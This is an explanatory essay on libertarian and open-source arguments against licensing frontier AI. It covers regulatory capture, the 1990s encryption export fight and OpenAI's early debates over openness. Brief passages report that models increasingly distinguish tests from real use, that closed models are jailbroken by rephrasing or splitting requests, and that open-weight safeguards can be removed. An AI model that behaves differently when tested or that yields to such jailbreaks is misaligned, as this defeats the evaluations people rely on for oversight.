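# Libertarian and Open-Source Opposition to AI Regulation, and the Fear of Concentrated Control over Superintelligence

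## The argument, its two roots and the case for oversight

Governments are deciding how tightly to control the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and people who expect AI to become very powerful disagree about what tight control would achieve. Some believe the most capable systems could do so much damage that nobody should build or release them without a public authority's approval. Others argue that requiring approval would leave these systems with a few companies and governments, and leave everyone else powerless against them. This second position draws on libertarian thought, which seeks to limit the state's powers, and on programmers' practice of sharing software freely, known since 1998 as open source.

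### Terms

Both sides are concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The rules under discussion mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that owns such a model chiefly owns a very long list of numbers called weights. In *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe weights as the strengths of the connections between the units of an artificial neural network. Training adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and modify the model.

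An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only through a service, which the developer can monitor, charge for or shut down. Full open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* (July 2026) describes openness in AI as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also expects developers to publish the training code and a detailed account of the training data. Many models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, so outsiders can run and modify them but cannot see how the developer made them.

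A government can regulate how companies develop AI or how people use it. Strict oversight here means binding rules on who may develop or release frontier models. Its strongest form is licensing, which forbids developing or releasing a model without prior permission. Other forms are mandatory testing and limits on computing power. Drafters often tie such duties to a FLOP threshold, so that they apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Rules on use cover what people do with AI, so fraud is the same offence whether committed with a chatbot or a telephone. Opponents of strict oversight usually accept rules on use but object to those on development and release. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society*, a classical-liberal essay, relies on existing criminal law to deal with AI-generated sexual images of children and any other crimes that arise.

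### The argument in four steps

The opponents' case runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. Strict oversight reduces the number of people and organisations who control it.
3. Nobody can reliably check those few, whether they are firms or states.
4. Wide access to the technology would check them, at a tolerable risk.

Proponents of the argument warn against concentration of power, in which a few people, firms or governments can impose their will and no one else can check them. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard gave one of the fullest statements of the argument in a 2023 essay.

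Many supporters of strict oversight also accept step 1, often more firmly than the opponents do. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the spreadsheet has only the ordinary reasons to dislike an AI monopoly.

Step 2 needs a comparison that its defenders do not always make. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, with or without regulation. Opponents of oversight therefore have to show that it reduces that number further, or keeps it low after costs have fallen.

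The argument depends most on step 4, which is in tension with step 1. If a system gives its holder a decisive advantage, then a copy held by someone murderous is a serious danger. Opponents therefore have to add two further claims. The first is that many holders with opposed interests will restrain one another. The second is that the capability, once widely held, will help defenders at least about as much as attackers. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, and wide access is safe only if it is true. Opponents also ask critics to count only the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. That is a fair request, but it leaves open how large the added harm is.

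### The libertarian root

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Friedrich Hayek, 1945) argues that every economy is planned, either by one authority or by many people separately, and that the better arrangement is the one that makes fuller use of what people know. Much of that knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place" and never reaches a central office. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone by next week. Statistics lose such details because they group unlike things together, but prices still convey enough for people to adjust. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users across the world economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared.

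*AI in a Free Society* applies the "fatal conceit", a phrase from the title of Hayek's last book, to AI regulation. It argues that regulators who try to design the outcome of the technology before it has developed repeat the central planner's mistake. This is a strong objection to an authority that decides which applications of AI should exist, because users will find purposes for a model that no official could have listed. The objection is weaker against a test of whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, which relies on scientific knowledge. Hayek allowed that for such knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", though he added that somebody must still choose the experts well.

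Another passage in the same article supports the opponents' case better. Hayek described a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, in which planning is delegated to organised industries. He called this monopoly, and remarked that many people talk about it but few like it when they see it. A small group of licensed laboratories that chose jointly with a regulator what the public may have would fit that description.

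The suspicion that regulated firms end up controlling their regulators is best known from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). "As a rule", he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from how it is designed and operated. Stigler reasoned from the state's unique power to coerce. An industry might ask the state for money, but newcomers will arrive to share any subsidy, so established firms do better to ask for control over who may enter. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and road haulage,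 where the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though more than 5,000 applications for certificates arrived each year.

Economists now speak of regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. A contributor to ProMarket marked the article's fiftieth anniversary by listing its weaknesses: the words "as a rule" claim far too much, the statistics are crude (as Stigler admitted), and the theory does not easily explain later events. In the 1970s and early 1980s the United States dismantled much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications, which had supposedly protected incumbents. It also expanded consumer and environmental regulation that many businesses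 disliked. In Stigler's own data, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. On his account, then, regulation protects the firms already in an industry, but not necessarily the biggest ones.

The economist Sam Peltzman has since put the point more moderately. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Step 2 requires only this moderate version, because a large, fixed cost of compliance can hurt competition even if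 nobody bribes or misleads anyone. Legislators can therefore reduce the effect by setting the threshold high enough that small developers fall below it.

Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules gain supporters. He had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew a good deal, and some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that firms want protection from competition and technological change, and that they get it most easily when a moral cause supplies the public reason. His example is laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, gain because their legal rivals have to close. Regulators are content because a uniform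 rule is simple to administer.

Opponents of AI licensing cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading laboratories as the bootleggers. The comparison is a useful warning to check who profits from a law. It doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong about the dangers of AI, and a law that enriches the laboratories may also reduce those dangers. Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

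In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016) turns this distrust into a default rule for technology policy. Under the precautionary principle, inventors need public officials' approval to develop and deploy something new until they can prove that it will do no harm. Thierer would instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. He would allow experiments unless somebody makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm, and let society deal with problems as they appear.

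He denies that this is an absolutist position, and he does not object to governments restricting uranium and bazookas. He thinks precaution makes sense where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not where it is improbable, distant or trivial. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a blog essay from the same school, concedes that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm, which leaves room to argue about any particular case. Two critics, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, charge in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* that some policymakers present precaution as hatred of machines to advance a libertarian agenda. Their complaint has some force against the rhetoric of the debate, but it does not address where the burden of proof should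 lie.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, applied the rule to proposals for worldwide control of AI. He argued that states would not comply, since they were all buying more computing power. American government agencies, for example, allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in the 2022 fiscal year, 209 per cent more than in 2018. He thought a regime that did work would be worse, because it would have to inspect every place where risky research might happen, and a government with that power could also control communication and movement. He quoted another analyst's view that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". His objection is step 3 of the argument, with the state as the unchecked few.

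Thierer's argument that regulation is futile is the weaker half of his case. He claims that AI research can go on at home with ordinary consumer hardware, so nobody could police it. That is true of much research, but not of training a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires a great many specialised chips. His point does hold after training, because a person who downloads finished weights can alter them with far less equipment.

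### The open-source root

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced in 1983 that he would write a complete operating system for anyone to use and share. He came to define free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on modified versions. He argued on moral grounds that if users cannot read and change a program, its developer decides what their computers do and so has power over them. To protect these freedoms, he wrote the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give its recipients the same rights.

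Stallman came from a community of programmers who called themselves hackers, a word that then meant people who programmed with skill and playfulness. In a 1984 book, the journalist Steven Levy described their ethic as the belief that access to computers should be unlimited, that information should be free, and that people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. The cypherpunks, who campaigned for public access to strong encryption in the 1990s, shared this ethic and came into conflict with the American government when they acted on it.

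Eric Raymond, who helped found the Open Source Initiative in 1998, offered a more practical reason for sharing. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he contrasted software built by a small closed group with software such as the Linux operating system, which thousands of volunteers improved in public. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers and programmers, someone will notice each fault and someone will see how to fix it. Experience has qualified this claim without refuting it, because publishing code allows people to review it but doesn't ensure that they will. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014, although anyone could have read the code.

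The Open Source Initiative now applies Raymond's point to AI. Anyone, including American security researchers and government evaluators, can examine and test published weights, and a ban would stop Americans from inspecting foreign models while everybody else went on using them. It applies Stallman's worry too. An organisation that runs an open model keeps its data on its own machines, can stay on one version, and can work offline. Without open models, small companies would depend on "a handful of proprietary APIs" (the connections through which a developer sells access to a closed model), at prices set by the incumbents who ask for the restrictions.

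Raymond's argument about source code applies only partly to model weights. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a frontier model's weights that way, and Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Outsiders can still usefully probe what a model does, and they can do it more thoroughly with the weights than through a paid service.

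Repair is the harder problem. A flaw in Linux mostly hurts the person running it, who wants the fix and installs it. If the flaw in an AI model is that it will help with an attack, someone who wants that help has no reason to install the fix.

### Where the two part ways

The two traditions both oppose licensing, but they are separate movements. Stallman is not a free-market libertarian. He regards proprietary software as an injustice, which makes him an unlikely ally for people who regard property as the foundation of liberty. Raymond is a libertarian, and in the 1990s he and Stallman quarrelled in public over whether to argue for shared code on moral or practical grounds. The Open Source Initiative does not object to government as such. It calls a more mindful approach to developing and releasing models "sensible", and it wants investment in evaluation research, open datasets and the security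 of shared software.

Many libertarians see nothing wrong with a closed model, because its developer paid for the training and may keep the result. *AI in a Free Society* predicts that open-source and proprietary systems will compete for customers, who will choose between the values of different companies as they choose between clothes or cars. Some open-source advocates would welcome a law requiring every laboratory to publish its weights, but these libertarians would strongly oppose it.

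Step 3 combines the fear of vendors in Stallman's tradition with the fear of planners in Hayek's. The two traditions can also differ on what "wide access" means in step 4. Open-source advocates mean having the weights on one's own computer, while market libertarians may mean only that several rival companies sell the service. Customers can switch between rival companies, but that offers little protection if one government can give orders to all the companies at once.

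### The case for strict oversight

Libertarians allow the state to stop one person from injuring another, and the case for oversight can start there. A misused model would mostly harm strangers who never agreed to the risk. The usual libertarian remedy is to let victims sue, or prosecutors charge, after the event. That works when someone can find the culprit, the culprit can pay, and the victims are alive to be compensated. None of these conditions would hold after an engineered epidemic. Only prevention can protect people in such a case, and rules on development and release are a form of prevention.

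In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published an assessment of the evidence on such harms, drawing on work that had appeared before December 2025. On biological weapons, they report that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that a novice with a model could succeed, and nobody yet knows how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits attackers.

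The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, so neither side of the debate can yet cite the offence-defence balance in its favour. The answer matters a great deal for step 4, because a defender can use the same agent to find the vulnerabilities first.

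Loss of control would weaken the four-step argument in a different way. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. All four steps concern who controls AI, and they assume that somebody does. If nobody can, a thousand owners cannot check one another, and each new copy adds another chance of an accident. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation, and stronger systems have appeared since. They also found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected in testing. Supporters of oversight take this as a reason for urgency, but it is also a problem for them because licensing relies on those tests.

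A company that finds criminals using its closed model can cut them off or withdraw the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, it can do neither. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. They also say open-weight models have large benefits, particularly for researchers and businesses with few resources. The Open Source Initiative replies that the research it has cited found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. Both statements can be true. People also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps, but the developer of a closed model can still respond when it discovers the misuse.

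Supporters of oversight can also answer step 3 by pointing out that private companies already hold the strongest closed models. In early 2026, most of these companies' risk management was voluntary. Twelve of them had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Competition pushes developers to put speed before caution, and commercial interest leads them to withhold important information. A regulator whom voters can indirectly dismiss and courts can overrule is a check on this power. Opponents can cite Stigler to reply that the regulator and the firms may come to want the same thing, but leaving the firms alone does not remove their power either.

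Under Thierer's own test for precaution, the remaining disagreement can be narrow. Releasing a dangerous model's weights would be irreversible and the harm might be catastrophic, so two of his conditions could be met. Nobody can currently establish whether the harm is also probable and immediate. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The researchers take no position on which policy to adopt.

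A follower of Yandle would consider the first error worse, because groups that made political sacrifices to get a rule will defend it long after the reasons for it have gone. Someone who fears an epidemic would consider the second worse. Some measures, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building the capacity to respond to new threats, avoid the dilemma because they don't require a decision about who may hold a model. Bengio and colleagues recommend neither side's remedy, but they expect safeguards to fail in some cases. These measures would be useful whether the failure began with a public download or inside a licensed laboratory.

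## The fight over encryption in the 1990s

The cypherpunks and the American government fought over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Civil-liberties groups, libertarians and software companies sided with the cypherpunks, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls. Some opponents of AI regulation now want to repeat that victory.

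### Encryption as a munition

American law restricted the export of encryption but not its use at home. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that encryption came under the laws that controlled trade in rocket launchers and nuclear weapons. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, as did anyone who offered a free encryption program for download. The government made clear that it would not license a product it could not break. Manufacturers did not want to lose the world market, so they tended to leave strong encryption out of their products, including those they sold to Americans.

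The government had serious reasons for restricting encryption. A senior State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), warned that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications. The police feared that it would make their wiretaps useless.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. He hurried it out because a bill before the Senate urged communications companies to keep messages readable by the government. Other people put copies on the internet, and the program soon spread abroad and could not be recalled. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible breach of the export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

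In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book that foreigners could buy and scan into a computer. The 1996 export rules still exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk.

The cypherpunks had expected this fight. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) that the state would try to stop the spread of encryption by citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders. "Many of these concerns will be valid", he wrote, but he welcomed the technology anyway. Eric Hughes cared more about privacy and did not expect governments or corporations to grant it out of kindness. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), he wrote that "Cypherpunks write code" and that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

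### The Clipper chip and key escrow

A company is much easier to pressure. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly drew up an alternative. Without a new law, the government persuaded AT&T to adopt the NSA's design and recall its original model. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

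The NSA's alternative was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. Manufacturers could freely export products that contained it. The chip used a strong cipher, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two government agencies each held one share of a copy of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
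2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key, which encrypted that call only.
3. The chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). This contained the serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips.
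4. The receiving chip tested the LEAF and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
5. Investigators with a wiretap recorded the call and its LEAF. They opened the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They sent the serial number to the two agencies, combined the shares they received into the unit key, and used that to recover the session key. They could then decrypt the call.

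NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, argued that the scheme was voluntary and that most Americans' telephone calls and faxes had little protection without it. This defence was reasonable, because an eavesdropper without the keys could not have listened to a Clipper call.

The government wanted to prevent a few people from misusing encryption, but its proposal created a central point of control over everyone who bought the chip, because whoever held the keys could listen. Splitting each key between two agencies guarded against one corrupt official, but both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered much less protection against a government that wanted to ignore the law. A thief who obtained the keys could listen too, and Blaze points out that a growing database of them would have been a very attractive target. The telephone AT&T had first planned didn't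 have this weakness, because only the two callers' devices ever held the key.

Blaze also found that the scheme would not reliably catch the few. He worked at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had given him a sample of a related device, which he tested to see how it enforced step 4. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether a LEAF contained the real session key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up LEAFs on his own chip until one passed, after roughly that many attempts, and send it with his call. The other telephone would accept the fake LEAF, and investigators who opened it would find nothing useful. Someone hiding from the police could therefore use the strong cipher without the back door, while the government still held the keys of honest users.

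*The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in 1994. NIST replied that key escrow had still met its basic objective and remained the only technology that offered both security and lawful wiretaps. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum. Programmers could increasingly add encryption to a product at almost no cost, whereas Clipper required a special chip. Only AT&T ever made a full product based on it.

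### Bernstein and the end of the export rules

Meanwhile the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, a paper about it, and a set of instructions in plain English. It later withdrew its claim over the paper. Bernstein argued that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

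In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him. They found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a licence first was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of censorship that American courts tolerate least. The judges objected above all to how licensing worked. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay an application indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

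The panel stressed the "narrowness" of its holding and took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code to encrypt things and have no interest in reading it. Some opponents of AI licensing cite the case, but a licensing law with definite criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would avoid most of the faults that the majority found.

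The victory lost its force as precedent in September 1999, when the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that more judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the government was changing its rules. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption after a technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

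The campaign against the controls had unusually broad support. The groups that filed briefs for Bernstein included the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the conservative Free Congress Foundation and the National Association of Manufacturers. Both Yandle's "Baptists", who act on principle, and his "bootleggers", who act for profit, wanted the controls removed, which made it hard for the government to keep them.

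Law-enforcement officials had warned that criminals and terrorists would benefit. Blaze checked this against the government's annual count of wiretaps. In the latest report he had, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. His explanation is that police can usually reach a computer that holds an unencrypted copy of the message or the key to it. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only wiretaps and date from before encrypted messaging became common on phones.

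### How far the precedent reaches

*How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, a 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents the cypherpunks as a model for AI policy. It rejects both a moratorium and government control, and it cites Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA surveillance secrets in 2013. Snowden advises programmers to build systems with no "head that the state can point a gun at". The 1990s support his advice, since the government could pressure AT&T but had no central point of control to target in PGP.

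The article's own remedy does not follow this advice. The article asks the leading AI companies to build models that refuse to violate people's rights, which would leave those companies in charge of what the models refuse. It also concedes that building such models is much harder than making unbreakable encryption. In 1996 testimony to a Senate committee, which the article quotes, Zimmermann warned of "a kind of one-wayness" in technology, because nobody can retract a system after deploying it. He wanted to stop the government from building surveillance into the telephone network, but his warning also counts against the article's side because it applies to publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

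Encryption is also a poor guide to the harm that wide access to AI might do, because it mainly protects the person who uses it. When a criminal encrypts his calls, the police lose some evidence but can look for it elsewhere. A general-purpose model can help its user defend a computer or break into someone else's, so we can learn very little from the wiretap figures about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. That question came up again in 2026 with the open-weight model Kimi K3.

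The two technologies differ just as much in cost. One student could write Snuffle, and PGP ran on a home computer. Only a few companies have the money and the scarce chips to train a frontier model from scratch. A government can pressure these companies as it once pressured AT&T, and Washington restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. The comparison with PGP works better once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then copy them as freely as they copied PGP. But the largest open-weight models need far more expensive hardware than Zimmermann's users owned.

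The case best supports step 3 of the opponents' four-step argument. Officials gave themselves nearly unlimited discretion over exports, proposed to hold the keys to private conversations, and retreated only after years of litigation and publicity. The case also supports step 4 for encryption, since the risk of wide access proved tolerable, at least in the first decade. It doesn't support step 1, because encryption never gave anyone a decisive advantage. Key escrow illustrates the worry behind step 2, but it would have concentrated access to people's conversations while the technology itself remained on general sale.

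### Are weights speech?

Some opponents of regulation hope that courts will protect AI models as the Ninth Circuit panel protected Snuffle. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that people use source code to exchange ideas, whereas the main purpose of weights is to tell a machine what to do.

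Researchers can still learn a lot by analysing weights with software, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make weights a means of communication. He borrows a comparison from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein would protect the research papers and source code behind a model, and he allows that a ban on weights could sometimes violate the rights of people who want to use the model.

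The law remains unsettled. The closest recent ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerns computer files for printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code only when someone uses it to express or communicate ideas, and that it does not protect "purely functional code." The company lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files expressed. Under this test, a researcher who shares model weights to demonstrate a finding would have a better claim than a company that releases them as a product, though neither could be sure of winning.

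Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign that the code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the docket shows no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Even a win would not guarantee the company a right to publish. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it.

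Courts also face the question of whether the First Amendment protects the text that models produce. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it does, and Daniel Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) argues the same for many chatbot outputs. Lyons reports that the first court to face the question said early in the case that it was "not prepared" to call such text speech, and the case then settled. A ruling that outputs are protected would help the owners of closed models at least as much as it would help anyone who publishes weights.

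Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, wants lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), doubts that such a victory would achieve what its supporters want. He predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling what people do with a model, the government would try to prevent companies from training it. The government had no comparable option against PGP, which one programmer could write on his own computer.

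## OpenAI's founding and its turn away from openness

The founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, started it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly because they feared that Google alone would end up controlling advanced AI. They hoped to spread AI almost as widely as Zimmermann had spread PGP, but found that they needed billions of dollars. Within five years OpenAI was selling access to its best model and keeping the weights private, though no law required it to withhold them.

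### A laboratory against monopoly

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these and other emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In June Altman described the mission as "individual empowerment" and said a distributed future seemed the safest.

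Altman's plan for running the laboratory was much less distributed. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". At this stage, Altman also promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

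The fear of monopoly was explicit in drafts of the founding announcement. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman's version said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published text was milder. In the copy reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders wanted AI to serve each person's own will and to be shared, "in the spirit of liberty", as widely and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely", which makes the original promise look broader than it was. The announcement also encouraged researchers to publish their work, promised to share any patents, and said that donors had committed $1 billion.

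Greg Brockman, another founder, explained the case for wide distribution in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he did not claim to have all the answers. His argument is step 4 of the opponents' argument. A month later Musk wrote that nobody should let one company or person control AI's power. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

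By then the founders had agreed in private that openness would be temporary. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger, and sent him an essay making the case. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, summarised the argument for his colleagues: if AI could improve itself very quickly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, open research would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that the laboratory should "start being less open" as the technology neared completion. He took the company's name to mean only that everyone would benefit from the finished AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to his message.

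The email does not prove that the founders were insincere. They had used the word "safely" in their announcement, and Brockman told the fact-checker that they might hold back a dangerous technology. But people who joined or supported OpenAI because of its name could not know that its leaders expected to become less open just as the technology became powerful.

### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

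In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and had to decide who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published their correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while it was defending itself against Musk, so the selection favours its side. Musk asked to be chief executive and to hold a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would soon change, and that he would be comfortable with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

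Brockman and Sutskever refused. They told Musk in September that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018.

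The two men were right not to rely on one owner's good intentions. But they wanted to divide control within a single laboratory, which is a weaker protection than having several. Two months earlier, Sutskever had urged his colleagues to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to a new company's chips. He feared falling behind Google, but if his plan had succeeded, everyone else would have had the same reason to fear OpenAI.

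### Bostrom's case against simple openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the founders' remedy, openness, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas. He expected the near-term effects to be good, because more people could use the technology cheaply and research would probably speed up a little. He had doubts about openness in the final stage before superintelligence, when developers would have to make the system do what they intended and society would have to ensure that whoever held it used it for the common good. He called these the control problem and the political problem.

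Openness helps with the political problem in one respect, by making a monopoly less likely. If everyone has the same algorithms, no developer can get far ahead by keeping a discovery secret. Bostrom quoted Musk's view that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

But in a close race, a developer that takes precautions risks falling behind. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can add it and still finish first, but one with only a month's lead would have to let a rival overtake it. The more rivals are near the front, the more likely one of them will go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

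Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would restrain one another. Laboratories that share code may build systems with the same flaw, and these could fail together. Even a stable balance between different systems might need a state strong enough to enforce the law among them. Without one, he suggested, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which attached themselves to a stronger power for safety. This is a serious problem for libertarians who rely on step 4 and also want a weak state.

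Sharing ideas can leave power with those who already have it. When everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data matter more, and governments and rich companies have the most of both. But if the last obstacle turned out to be a single missing idea, openness could let a small group add that idea to what everyone had shared and win. Bostrom couldn't say which outcome was more likely.

His paper also identifies the weakness in Sutskever's plan. Starting open and closing later would secure the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers. But a laboratory that can reverse its openness has made no "credible commitment" to share advanced AI, so the public gets little protection against monopoly.

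Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance, which lets outsiders supervise a project without access to its code. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed over how much to publish. She also thought many people were right to fear concentrated power.

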